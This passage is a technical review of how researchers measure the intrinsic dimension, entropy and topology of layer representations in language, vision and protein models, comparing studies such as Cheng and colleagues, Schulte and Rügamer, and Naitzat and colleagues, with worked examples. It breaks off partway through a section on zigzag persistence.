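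Neighbours were also most similar in meaning in the low-dimensional layers. For proteins, the researchers measured how many neighbours belonged to the same superfamily, a group with common ancestry and similar structure, and ignored close relatives to make the test harder. About 80 per cent of a protein's ten nearest neighbours shared its superfamily on the plateau, compared with 40 per cent in the last hidden layer. In Image GPT, neighbours shared an image category most often about 40 per cent of the way through the network, where the dimension of the two larger models was lowest. Valeriani and colleagues therefore suggest using the dimension curve to choose a layer when no labels are available. For protein searches, using a plateau layer instead of the last one improved on an existing method by about 6 per cent.

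Cheng and colleagues then studied five language models, each with 32 layers and about seven or eight billion parameters. They took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, split them into five sets of 10,000, and recorded the last token's vector at every layer. The estimated dimension was in the tens, although the vectors have 4,096 coordinates. In Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia and OLMo, the main peak in dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, an older model from Meta, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, but it was as high as the first only in OLMo.

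### Shuffled text and early checkpoints

To test whether the architecture produces the peak regardless of input, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection and repeated the measurement. The dimension then stayed low at every layer, even though random word sequences are at least as varied as real ones. This suggests that the peak depends on something the models do with coherent text. The chosen k often differed between real and shuffled text (for example, 32 and 128 for Llama 3 on a collection of novels), so the two curves don't always describe neighbourhoods of the same size. But the curves are stable when k is halved or doubled, so this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

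The peak also grew during Pythia's training. Cheng and colleagues describe it as absent from untrained models, but the earliest checkpoint for which they list a value of k is step 512 of 143,000, when training had already begun. Valeriani and colleagues measured Image GPT before training and found a flat curve. Its first peak appeared early in training, and the dip in the layers after it deepened later. In ESM-2, the peak also appeared before the plateau sank to its low values.

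### What the peak contains

Cheng and colleagues trained probes on each layer. From the start of the peak, or slightly before it, the probes became much worse at recovering the length of a sentence. They also became worse at identifying which of 1,000 words it contained, though this ability partly returned in later layers. Other probes were trained to detect whether two adjacent words had been swapped, a random word had replaced a noun or verb, or two clauses were in the wrong order. Their accuracy generally reached or neared its maximum within the peak and then stayed there. The accuracy of linear classifiers for film review sentiment and toxic comments levelled off in the same layers. In OPT, the peak came late and the probe results shifted later as well, which is evidence that the two are linked.

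Cheng and colleagues also compared neighbours across layers using information imbalance. This measure takes each input's nearest neighbour in one layer, finds its rank among the input's neighbours in another layer, averages these ranks and multiplies by 2/N, where N is the number of inputs. A value near 0 means that the original layer predicts neighbours in the other layer, and a value near 1 means that it does no better than chance. From A to B in the four-word example, every nearest neighbour drops to second place out of three, so the imbalance is 2 × 2/4 = 1. In the language models, layers at the peak predicted neighbours in the model's first layer poorly, but peak layers of different models predicted one another's neighbours well.

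These results seem to contradict those of Valeriani and colleagues, who found the most semantic structure after the peak, where the dimension is low. Cheng and colleagues point to differences in method. They used the last token and trained probes, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged the tokens and counted neighbours with the same label. The second difference alone could explain the disagreement. A probe can find one useful direction among many and ignore the rest, but neighbours share a label only if variation unrelated to the label is small. A probe could therefore read a property from a layer where the dimension is high, and a later layer could shrink the other variation so that inputs sharing that property become neighbours. Valeriani and colleagues' protein results fit this account, because the label overlap rises throughout the peak and levels off on the plateau.

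The pattern is less regular for language. In a preliminary test by Valeriani and colleagues, dimension had three peaks and two dips across the layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the first dip, so the rule of choosing a layer at a dip worked only if one knew which dip to choose.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the peak with the models' next-token prediction error across the 15 combinations of model and text collection. Models whose peak began earlier predicted better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the error. The height of the peak correlated more weakly with the error (−0.46, p = 0.09). The 15 combinations include only five models, so they are not independent, and all the late peaks come from OPT. Neither correlation is therefore strong evidence that an early or high peak makes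 a model better.

### Dimension and brain recordings

The middle layers of language models have long been the best at predicting brain activity in people who hear the same words. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, asked whether dimension could explain this. They used fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. For each layer of a model, they fitted a linear map from the layer's activations to the signal in each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) and measured how well the map predicted the signal. They then correlated this accuracy with the layer's dimension, estimated from separate text.

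The table gives the correlation across layers, averaged over voxels. The second row uses the number of principal components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance. The third uses the participation ratio, which measures how evenly variance is spread.

| Measure of dimension | OPT 125M | OPT 1.3B | OPT 13B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIDE | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
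| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The relation was weak in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound rather than meaning, and strong in regions associated with language. In OPT 1.3B, layer 17 predicted the brain best. In later layers, a readout of the next token became much more accurate while brain prediction got worse. Cheng and Antonello take this as evidence that a model first composes a description of its input and then turns it into a prediction, and that only the first phase resembles what the brain does.

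However, a high correlation across layers between dimension and brain prediction is easy to get, because any two smooth curves that peak in the middle layers will correlate. The evidence from training is more persuasive. In Pythia, the layer with the highest dimension and the layer that best predicted the brain both shifted during training, and both settled at layer 13. A simpler explanation than shared abstraction is that a linear map can use more directions when a layer's variance is spread across many of them, so such a layer may fit brain signals better regardless of what those directions represent. Ruling this out would require comparing two layers with equal spread but different content.

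### Measuring the spread of variance

Matrix-based entropy starts from the table of dot products K = ZZᵀ, where Z is a layer's matrix. Let pᵢ be each eigenvalue's share of their sum. The entropy of order α is

S_α = ln(Σᵢ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

and in the limit α → 1, the usual choice, it becomes

S₁ = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if all the variance lies along one direction and ln m if it is spread evenly over m directions. In the four-word example, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 for both layers, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Raising e to that power gives 1.4 effective directions. The participation ratio of 1.22 comes from the same calculation with α = 2.

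These values are for centred layers. Without centring, adding 10 to the first coordinate of every word in layer A lowers the entropy to 0.09, even though the arrangement of the words hasn't changed. The entropy drops because most of the sum of squares now lies along the direction from the origin to the middle of the cloud.

This makes published entropy curves hard to compare. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, apply the formula to the tokens within one prompt, which measures how varied those tokens are. Schulte and Rügamer centre the vectors and compare different prompts. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, leave the vectors uncentred and average over many tokens before applying the formula.

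| Study | Rows of the matrix | Models | Entropy over depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | Tokens of one prompt | Pythia 410M | Dips in the middle |
| Schulte and Rügamer | Last tokens of 10,000 prompts | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B | Rises early, falls later |
| Goel and colleagues | 32 averages over selected tokens | Qwen3-4B | High, low, then a peak at layer 28 of 0 to 35 |
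| Goel and colleagues | 32 averages over selected tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | High at the first layer, drops, then peaks at layer 26 or 27 of 0 to 31 |

The curves for Pythia have nearly opposite shapes, but both can be right, because in the middle of the network the tokens of one prompt may become more alike while different prompts become more distinct. The late peaks that Goel and colleagues report don't contradict the early peaks in dimension either, because the measurements differ in almost every respect. The values Goel and colleagues report are also low. The last layer of Qwen3-4B scores 0.044, which by the formula means that one direction carries over 99 per cent of the sum of squares. Without centring, that direction may be little more than the average vector.

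### Middle layers on practical tasks

Skean and colleagues tested whether a language model's last layer provides the best vectors for use in other tasks. They scored vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, including classifying, clustering and reranking texts. The models included transformers such as Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, as well as Mamba, which processes text through a running state instead of attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

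The best of many layers is bound to show some gain over a single fixed one, so the low end of that range isn't impressive. A gain of 16 per cent is harder to dismiss, as is the fact that the best layers cluster around the middle instead of appearing at random depths. Either way, it makes sense for anyone using a language model's vectors for another purpose to try a few middle layers and choose among them on data kept separate from the final test.

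In most of the vision transformers in the same study (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), accuracy instead rose all the way to the last layers. But AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image, did best in its middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict what comes next, causes this peak in the middle. Results from Image GPT fit this conclusion, but those from ESM-2 don't. ESM-2 learns by filling gaps, as BEiT and MAE do, yet its middle layers grouped proteins twice as well as its last hidden layer. A broader explanation is that the last layers specialise in the output the model is trained to produce, which may be closer to or further from the task being tested.

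Entropy is only a rough guide to the best layer. Across the layers of Pythia 410M, it was related to task performance, but less strongly than measures based on small changes to the input, such as swapped characters, and measures of how sharply the sequence of token vectors turns.

Goel and colleagues used entropy to choose a layer for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens at once and a large model checks them. This saves time if the large model accepts many of the tokens. The draft model works from activations in one or more of the large model's layers. With Qwen3-4B in one standard setting, the large model accepted an average of 4.00 tokens per pass when the draft model used the last layer, 4.24 when it used layer 28, which had the highest entropy, and 4.20 when it used a common default of three layers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 4.40 for the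 last layer, 4.58 for the layer chosen by entropy and 4.64 for the default three.

One well-chosen layer can do about as well as three chosen by position. But Llama's first layer also has high entropy, so the researchers had to add a rule that a single layer must come from the second half of the network. Spread-out variance may just as well reflect the variety of the input tokens as anything the model has computed from them.

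### Whether dimension can rise at all

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension of a representation cannot rise from one layer to the next, and that a rising dimension curve must therefore reflect something else.

The dimension that TwoNN, GRIDE and similar methods aim at is the pointwise dimension. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the share of all possible inputs whose activations lie within distance r of a point x. The dimension at x is

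d(x) = lim (r → 0) ln μ(B(x, r)) / ln r

In a plane, for example, shrinking r by a factor of 10 cuts the share by a factor of 100, which gives 2.

A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L. If a layer is Lipschitz, all inputs within distance r of x land within distance Lr of the layer's output for x, so the share of outputs within Lr of that point is at least the share of inputs within r of x. The share near the output therefore cannot shrink faster than the share near x as r goes to zero. The factor L does not affect the limit, because ln L stays fixed while ln r goes to minus infinity. So the dimension after the layer is at most the dimension before it.

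Nearly every operation in a standard network is Lipschitz, including weighted sums, convolutions, the usual activation functions, pooling, normalisation and residual additions. Ordinary attention is not Lipschitz over unbounded inputs, but it is on any bounded set, so the theorem holds there. Schulte and Rügamer also consider whether the data might lie on several separate surfaces, perhaps one per category. The theorem would then apply to each surface, but the dimension estimates for single ImageNet categories still rose in ResNet-34.

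The argument goes further for language models. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible prompts can be listed one by one, and so can the points they reach in any layer. If a ball is centered on the point for a prompt with nonzero probability and then shrunk, the share of inputs inside it stops falling once it reaches that prompt's own probability. Every layer of every language model therefore has pointwise dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer exempt images because pictures, unlike words, can blend smoothly into one another, and they treat the rounding of pixel values as a technical detail.

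They conclude that the curves don't follow the true dimension even approximately. They reproduced the usual early rise with 10,000 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and looked for its cause. The width of the layers can't explain it, because all three models use 4,096 coordinates throughout. The angles between vectors can't explain it either, because they hardly changed over depth. The distances did change. In the early layers, the first and second neighbours moved away by about as much as the 32nd and 64th, so the ratios shrank towards 1 and the estimates rose, as they did when the four words moved apart by 10.

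Schulte and Rügamer connect this growth in distance to the growing length of the vectors. But length alone can't explain the rise in estimated dimension, because doubling every vector doubles every distance and leaves the ratios unchanged. In the convolutional networks they tested, the vectors tended to get shorter. They also suggest that the rise may come from variance spreading over more directions, which no theorem rules out. This explanation is more convincing, because matrix-based entropy followed the estimated dimension closely in language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks.

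### Finite distances

The theorem is correct, but it concerns the limit where distances shrink to zero, which the estimators never reach in practice. Schulte and Rügamer's own proof that TwoNN and related methods estimate the pointwise dimension requires the number of points to grow without limit and the distances between neighbours to shrink to zero. With 10,000 prompts and an estimated dimension of 20 or more, those distances are still far from zero.

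Suppose a layer stretches the thin strip until it is as wide as it is long. This is a Lipschitz map, and the true dimension is 2 before and after. With 1,000 points, however, the TwoNN estimate rises from about 1 to about 2, and the entropy rises from almost 0 to ln 2, or 0.69. The higher estimate doesn't contradict the theorem. It reflects a real change, because at the distances between sampled points, the cloud varied in one direction before the stretch and now varies in two.

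The result that language has dimension zero depends on the same limit. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but the gaps between the meaningful ones are still far too small for a sample of 10,000 to reveal. Under the strict definition, images also have dimension zero, because computers store pixels and activations with a finite number of digits. The strict definition therefore gives zero for every layer of every network, so it can't be used to compare layers.

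Schulte and Rügamer propose that any reliable estimator of dimension should at least give estimates that don't rise over the layers of a Lipschitz network. This seems too strict, because an estimator that met the requirement on the strip would have to count the width as a full dimension from the start, however narrow the strip. It would then have to count rounding errors too.

Their objection still rules out the common description of an early peak as the network unfolding a low-dimensional surface into a higher-dimensional one, because a network cannot do that. The peak shows that inputs differ from their neighbours in more directions at the distances sampled, and it should be reported with the number of inputs and the value of k. Even with the same k, these distances can vary, because the k-th neighbour may be much further away in one layer than in another.

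It is still unclear how much of the peak in estimated dimension reflects the spread of variance, because two curves with the same shape don't prove a common cause. One could test this by whitening each layer, which rescales its principal directions to equal variance. Directions with almost no variance would have to be removed first, since whitening would inflate their noise. If every layer kept the same number of directions, entropy would then be at the same maximum in all of them. If the peak in estimated dimension also disappeared, uneven variance caused it, and the simpler entropy calculation would be enough. If the peak remained, it would have to come from curvature, clusters or other structure that entropy doesn't measure. Repeating the test on shuffled text would show whether coherent language changes anything besides the spread.

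## Connected pieces and loops within each layer

Dimension and entropy describe how widely a cloud of points spreads, but not whether it forms separate pieces or a ring. Topology studies these features of shape, which don't depend on exact distances. Persistent homology measures them in a finite set of points, without using labels.

### Joining points at a growing distance

An edge connects any two points whose distance is at most a chosen threshold. Three points that all have edges between them form a filled triangle, four form a solid tetrahedron, and so on in higher dimensions. Points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts are called simplices. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that also includes all their faces, such as the sides and corners of a triangle.

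Betti numbers count the features of a complex. β₀ is the number of separate pieces, β₁ the number of independent loops that no triangles fill, and β₂ the number of enclosed voids. A hollow sphere, for example, has Betti numbers (1, 0, 1).

In the four-word example, the complex changes at three distances:

| Threshold | New edges in layer A | New edges in layer B | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
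| 0 | none | none | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | cat–car, bug–bus | cat–bug, car–bus | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | cat–bug, car–bus | cat–car, bug–bus | 1 | 1 |
| 3.16 | cat–bus, car–bug | cat–bus, car–bug | 1 | 0 |

At a threshold of 3, the four edges form the outline of a rectangle, which is a loop. At 3.16, the diagonals appear and triangles fill the rectangle.

A computer finds loops with linear algebra:

β₁ = edges − rank(∂₁) − rank(∂₂)

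The matrix ∂₁ has a row for each point and a column for each edge, with a 1 in the rows of the edge's two endpoints. The matrix ∂₂ has a row for each edge and a column for each triangle, with a 1 in the rows of the triangle's three sides. Both ranks are computed modulo 2. The number of independent loops is the number of edges minus the rank of ∂₁, and the number of those that triangles fill is the rank of ∂₂. β₁ is the difference between the two. For the four words, β₁ is 4 − 3 − 0 = 1 at a threshold of 3 and 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 at 3.16.

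Persistent homology raises the distance threshold from zero and records where each feature appears and disappears. Each feature becomes a bar between those two distances, and the full set of bars is the barcode. Analysts usually take long bars as real structure and short ones as noise. For the four words, three of the bars for connected pieces end at 1, 1 and 3, and the fourth never ends. The loop has a short bar from 3 to 3.16.

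Both layers have exactly this barcode, although every word has a different nearest neighbour in each. Layers with identical barcodes can therefore group the inputs differently, though different barcodes do show that the two clouds have different shapes. Separate barcodes also can't show whether a loop in one layer is the same loop as in the next, a problem that zigzag persistence addresses.

### Betti numbers over depth

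One influential idea is that a classifier works by simplifying the shape of each class, layer by layer. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) tested this idea in *Topology of deep neural networks*, using artificial data with known Betti numbers.

| Data set | Class a | Class b | Betti numbers of a | Betti numbers of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-I | Nine disks | A large disk with nine holes, one around each disk | (9, 0) | (1, 9) |
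| D-II | Nine solid rings | Nine solid rings, each interlocked with one from class a | (9, 9, 0) | (9, 9, 0) |
| D-III | Nine hollow spheres | A larger sphere around each, and a ball inside it | (9, 0, 9) | (18, 0, 9) |

They trained at least 30 networks of each design, with depths of four to ten layers, until the networks classified every training point correctly and misclassified about 0.01 per cent of new points. They computed the Betti numbers of class a in every layer.

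Naitzat and colleagues linked each point to its k nearest neighbours and measured distance as the number of steps along these links. Layers stretch some regions and shrink others, so the same threshold in ordinary distance would not work for every layer. They chose k and the step threshold so that the Betti numbers computed for the input matched the known ones, then kept both settings for all layers. For D-I, k was 14 and points up to two steps apart counted as connected.

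In nearly every network, each class ended as a single piece without holes. The early layers mostly changed distances, and the Betti numbers fell mainly in the later layers. In networks with fewer layers, the last layers reduced them more. The interlocked rings were the hardest to simplify, and some loops remained through many layers.

The speed of the change depended on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its weighted sum. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, reduced the Betti numbers fastest. Leaky ReLU, which here multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, was slower, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps every number to between −1 and 1, was slowest.

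The same order appeared on MNIST. Naitzat and colleagues reduced the digit images to 50 principal components and trained networks with ten layers of ten units to tell one digit from the rest. The table gives β₀ + β₁ + β₂ for the digit 0 at two thresholds.

| Layer | tanh, 1.5 | Leaky ReLU, 1.5 | ReLU, 1.5 | tanh, 2.5 | Leaky ReLU, 2.5 | ReLU, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 525 | 525 | 525 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
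| 2 | 356 | 182 | 106 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 145 | 16 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 3.5, the total was already 1 in the input. How much a network appears to simplify a class therefore depends on the threshold, and for real data nobody knows the right answer in advance. Three smaller data sets, of pulsar signals, banknotes and motor faults, showed the same trend.

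Naitzat and colleagues explain the gap between ReLU and tanh by noting that ReLU sends many inputs to the same output, so it can collapse part of a cloud to a point. Tanh is a homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse), which can't change topology in exact arithmetic. They attribute the topological changes in tanh networks to rounding.

A weakness of this explanation is that leaky ReLU is also a homeomorphism, yet its results on MNIST are much closer to ReLU's than to tanh's. The shape can also get simpler without rounding. The weights between layers can collapse directions whatever the activation function, and the step from ten or more units to the final two must collapse some. Even a one-to-one layer can lower the measured Betti numbers by moving two pieces so close together that the neighbour links join them. The experiments give good evidence that the measured shape gets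 simpler, but they don't establish why some activation functions simplify it faster.

Evidence from other networks is mixed. *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (2024) reports that Wheeler and colleagues found that better-trained networks tend to have more complex representations. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier result, since it compares amounts of training and not layers, but it makes it seem less likely that training generally simplifies representations.

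### Interlocked classes

Betti numbers describe each class separately, so they don't capture how two classes are positioned relative to each other. Two interlocked rings have the same Betti numbers as two rings lying side by side, but a flat boundary can separate only the side-by-side rings.

In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim (2026) study the linking number, which counts how often one closed curve winds through another. To compute it, one draws both curves on a flat surface, assigns +1 or −1 to each crossing between them according to its direction, and halves the sum. The linking number is 1 or −1 for two interlocked rings and 0 for two separate rings.

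A plain ReLU network with three units per layer provably cannot separate interlocked rings, however many layers it has.

1. If a flat boundary separates two curves, each can shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other, so their linking number is 0. The network must therefore change it from 1 to 0.
2. Multiplying by an invertible weight matrix can change only the sign of the linking number.
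3. ReLU can be carried out gradually, by sliding one coordinate at a time from its old value to its new one. If the curves are apart at the end, they never touch on the way, so the linking number stays the same.
4. A weight matrix that isn't invertible flattens space onto a plane or a line, where linked curves must meet. Later layers can't separate points that have become identical.

Such a network can still merge pieces and fill holes, so its Betti numbers may fall even though it can't solve the task. It can unlink the rings if it can fold space, for example with |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x), which a residual connection makes possible, or if each layer has a fourth unit.

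The proof relies on the width limit, so it applies less directly to networks used in practice, whose layers have hundreds or thousands of units. Ren and Lim estimated linking between classes in CIFAR-10 and report that networks that cannot fold tended to have more trouble telling strongly linked pairs apart. This is a correlation, and strongly linked classes may also be hard to tell apart for other reasons.

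### Representation topology divergence

A topological measure can detect the change of partners in the four-word example only if it keeps track of which point represents which word. Representation topology divergence (RTD), which Barannikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this by combining the two layers' distance tables.

RTD combines the two layers' distance tables by keeping the smaller of the two distances for each pair of inputs. Two inputs are therefore connected in the combined table as soon as either layer connects them. RTD then measures how much later topological features form in one layer alone than in the combined table, and adds up the delays. If the layers agree on every distance, RTD is zero.

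A cheaper version, RTD-lite, considers only pieces. It uses the minimum spanning tree (MST), the set of edges with the smallest total length that joins all the points. The lengths of these edges are the distances at which pieces merge. If w and v are the distance tables of the two layers,

RTD-lite(w, v) = MST(w) − MST(min(w, v))

The merges in layer A occur at distances 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 5. In the combined table, "cat" and "bus" are each at distance 1 from both "car" and "bug". Three edges of length 1 are therefore enough to connect all four words, and RTD-lite is 5 − 3 = 2. The combination also contains a loop that lasts from distance 1 to 3.16, much longer than the loop in either layer, because it joins neighbours by spelling to neighbours by meaning.

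In practice, users first divide each layer's distances by their 90th percentile, as Klabunde and colleagues describe. The default is to compute RTD on ten random subsets of 500 inputs and average the results. The two directions of comparison can give different values, so users normally average those too.

The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) summarises the original tests of RTD on two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. During training, the RTD between a network's current activations and its final ones fell. Comparing layers could also detect images that had shifted away from the training data. RTD between trained networks correlated well with how often their predictions disagreed, though the survey calls for more experiments on this point.

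RTD has no upper limit and tends to grow with the number of inputs, since n points have n − 1 merges and each can add a delay. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, also found that a few very long bars from a small number of inputs sometimes dominate the total. CKA has the same weakness to outliers.

They propose two alternatives. The first, SRTD, compares the table of smaller distances with the table of larger ones, which makes it symmetric. Its simpler version gives 9 − 3 = 6 for the four-word example, because every merge in the table of larger distances happens at 3. The second, normalised topological similarity, compares only the order in which pieces merge and gives a rank correlation between −1 and 1. This scale makes results easier to interpret across networks and data sets, but the measure discards how far apart the pieces are.

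### Topological RSA

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, take a simpler approach. They keep ordinary RSA's comparison of distance tables but first flatten the smallest and largest distances:

- 0 if d ≤ l
- (d − l)/(u − l) if l < d < u
- 1 if d ≥ u

Here d is the distance between two inputs, and l and u are a lower and an upper threshold. The method uses thresholds because very small distances may be mostly measurement noise, and because it hardly matters whether two clearly distinct inputs are far apart or very far apart. If l and u are nearly equal, the table shows little more than which inputs are neighbours. If l is zero and u is the maximum distance, the method is the same as ordinary RSA.

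With l = 1 and u = 3, each layer of the four-word example has two pairs at 0 and four pairs at 1. The correlation between the two layers' lists is −0.5, compared with −0.38 for the original distances, so the measure clearly reflects the change of partners.

In another version, each table entry is the length of the shortest path that steps only between inputs less than u apart. This makes the measure far more sensitive to connections between distant parts of a cloud. In one example, 40 points lie along a figure of eight. If the two strands touch in the middle, many paths can take a shortcut there, but if the strands narrowly miss each other, those paths must go all the way round. Ordinary distances barely differ between the two cases.

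Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether such tables help to match corresponding parts of different brains or networks. In the brain data, from 24 people who looked at 62 pictures, they tried to identify each of eight visual regions in one person from the other people's data. The best setting flattened the lowest 40 per cent and the highest 35 per cent of distances, but settings that emphasised topology did not differ significantly from those close to ordinary RSA (p = 0.434).

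For networks, Lin and Kriegeskorte trained ten copies of a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and identified each layer from the other nine copies. Again there was no significant difference at low noise. When they added more noise to the distances, the settings closer to ordinary RSA did better. This counts against the argument that flattening removes noise, and they advise against replacing ordinary RSA in general. More usefully, discarding most of the variation among small and large distances had almost no effect on how well layers were identified, which suggests that most of the information distinguishing one layer from another is in the middle range.

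### Locating class separation with HOLE

Labeling the points is another way to restore their identity. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) tracks the pieces in each layer as the threshold grows and shows which classes each piece contains. The tool ignores loops and voids because its purpose is to find where a network separates its classes.

The tool scores the pieces at each threshold on purity and homogeneity. Purity is the share of inputs that have the most common label in their piece. Homogeneity is the share of inputs that lie in the piece holding most of their class, although other authors often use the word for something closer to purity. The tool then picks the threshold with the highest value of 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity.

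For their main test, Athreya and Rosen fine-tuned a vision transformer with twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, on CIFAR-10 to 96 per cent accuracy. With 200 test images, 20 per class, homogeneity stayed near 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. The number of pieces fell from about 199 to 33, while purity stayed above 0.95.

The rule for choosing the threshold may make the jump exaggerate how suddenly classes emerge. If every image is its own piece, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 10/200 = 0.05, so the combined score is 0.715. Suppose a middle layer had a threshold with purity 0.6 and homogeneity 0.9, which would be clear evidence of class structure. Its combined score would be only 0.69, so the tool would instead choose the threshold that leaves 200 separate images. Plotting purity and homogeneity at every threshold would show whether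 the change is that abrupt.

Athreya and Rosen also applied the tool to a BERT model fine-tuned to label words in news text as persons, organisations, places, other names or none of these. In the last layer, sets of up to 75 words formed visible groups by type. This supports the claim that the tool works on text, but a picture of the last layer doesn't show which layer the groups first appear in.

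In further tests, covering 10 per cent of each image with random black and white pixels reduced accuracy from 96 to 62 per cent, and the classes merged at much lower thresholds. Storing the weights with 8 bits reduced accuracy by 2 points, but homogeneity at layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Athreya and Rosen interpret this fall as damage that doesn't show up in accuracy. However, the unchanged network scored 0.77 at that layer in the first test and 0.71 in this one, a difference between runs more than half as large as the reported fall.

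### Sampling, distance and cost

Barcodes are stable, meaning that small errors in the activations change them only slightly. If no distance between two points changes by more than some amount, the ends of each long bar move by at most that amount, and only short bars can appear or vanish.

Adding or removing even one input can change the pieces and loops considerably. If layer A contained a fifth word at the centre of the rectangle, 1.58 from each of the others, the last two pieces would merge at 1.58 instead of 3, and the loop would never form. Athreya and Rosen repeated their analysis with ten random selections of images, which is a better check than relying on the stability theorem, and found 9 or 10 large clusters in the last layer each time.

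Estimating the Betti numbers of an underlying shape takes far more points than describing a sample. Naitzat and colleagues used 2,600 points for a flat shape and about 10,000 for shapes in three dimensions. Real layers often have an estimated dimension in the tens, so any practical sample is too sparse to support claims about the true shape of "all cat images".

The choice of distance also affects what counts as a piece. HOLE uses cosine distance by default, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, so it ignores the growing length of vectors in a residual stream. Counting steps between neighbours removes differences in density as well. Both choices make layers easier to compare, but each discards information that a later layer may use.

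Finding connected pieces takes little computation because it requires only the distances between pairs of inputs, about 50 million for 10,000 inputs. Finding loops requires triangles, and 1,000 inputs can form 166 million of them. Naitzat and colleagues needed up to 30 minutes to compute a single Betti number in a layer of 50 units, and in 2020 they considered full persistent homology on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet largely out of reach. RTD reduces the computation by using small subsets of the inputs, but this also makes the sample sparser.

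### What topology adds to clustering

When an analysis covers only connected pieces, persistent homology gives essentially the same result as single-linkage clustering, a much older method that repeatedly merges the two clusters with the closest pair of points. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge this and argue that their contribution is the labels, the choice of distances and the linked displays.

Single linkage is known to merge distinct groups when a chain of intermediate points connects them. A few ambiguous pictures between cats and dogs may be enough. This could be one reason HOLE found classes only in the last layers of its vision transformer, while density-peak clustering found separate peaks in the middle layers of another. The networks and data also differed, so testing this explanation would require running both methods on one network. Until then, density peaks or neighbourhood overlap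 are the safer choice for locating class separation.

Mapper graphs avoid some of the chaining by clustering the point cloud in slices. In *TopoAlign*, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) sort the points by vector length, divide them into overlapping slices, cluster each slice and link clusters that share inputs. Building a graph for each of two layers and matching clusters by their members shows which groups split or merge between the layers. The result depends on the number of slices, their overlap and the clustering radius, so a split that appears under only one setting is weak evidence.

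Persistent homology can detect loops, which clustering cannot. Lin and Kriegeskorte give the example of striped patterns whose orientation turns through a full cycle, which should form a ring in many possible representations, even if the ring is uneven. A researcher could look for one long loop bar in each layer and check that the inputs around the loop are in the right order. Random clouds with the same number of points and the same variance in each direction would show how long a loop bar can get by chance.

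## Following topological features from layer to layer

Links both appear and disappear from one layer to the next. Ordinary persistent homology requires a link to stay once it has formed, so it can't match the loops of one layer with those of the next. Zigzag persistence, which Carlsson and de Silva introduced in 2010, allows links to disappear as well as appear. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) uses it to follow loops through the layers of language models.

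### Building the zigzag

The method turns each layer into a simplicial complex and then connects neighbouring layers through what they share.

1. Run N prompts through the frozen model and save the last token's vector at every layer, so that each prompt is one point per layer.
2. In each layer, link every point to its k nearest neighbours.
3. Fill in the triangles and higher-dimensional simplices, as in an ordinary complex. Call the result K₁ for layer 1, K₂ for layer 2, and so forth.
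4. Between each pair of adjacent layers, insert their intersection, which keeps only the points, links and filled simplices that both layers contain.
5. Put everything in order: K₁ ⊇ K₁∩K₂ ⊆ K₂ ⊇ K₂∩K₃ ⊆ K₃ and so on. With 32 layers this gives 63 complexes.

Each intersection lies inside both of its neighbours, so every piece or loop in it has a definite counterpart in the layer before and the layer after, unless it merges with another piece or gets filled in. A theorem guarantees that the sequence splits into bars in only one way, each with one start and one end.

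In the slides for a talk, *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi (2025) explains that linking neighbours helps because it is hard to choose one radius that suits every layer. Naitzat and colleagues give much the same reason.

In the four-word example with k = 1, layer A links "cat" to "car" and "bug" to "bus", while layer B links "cat" to "bug" and "car" to "bus". The layers share no links, so their intersection consists of four separate words.

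| | Layer A | Intersection | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pieces | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Bar 1 | present | present | present |
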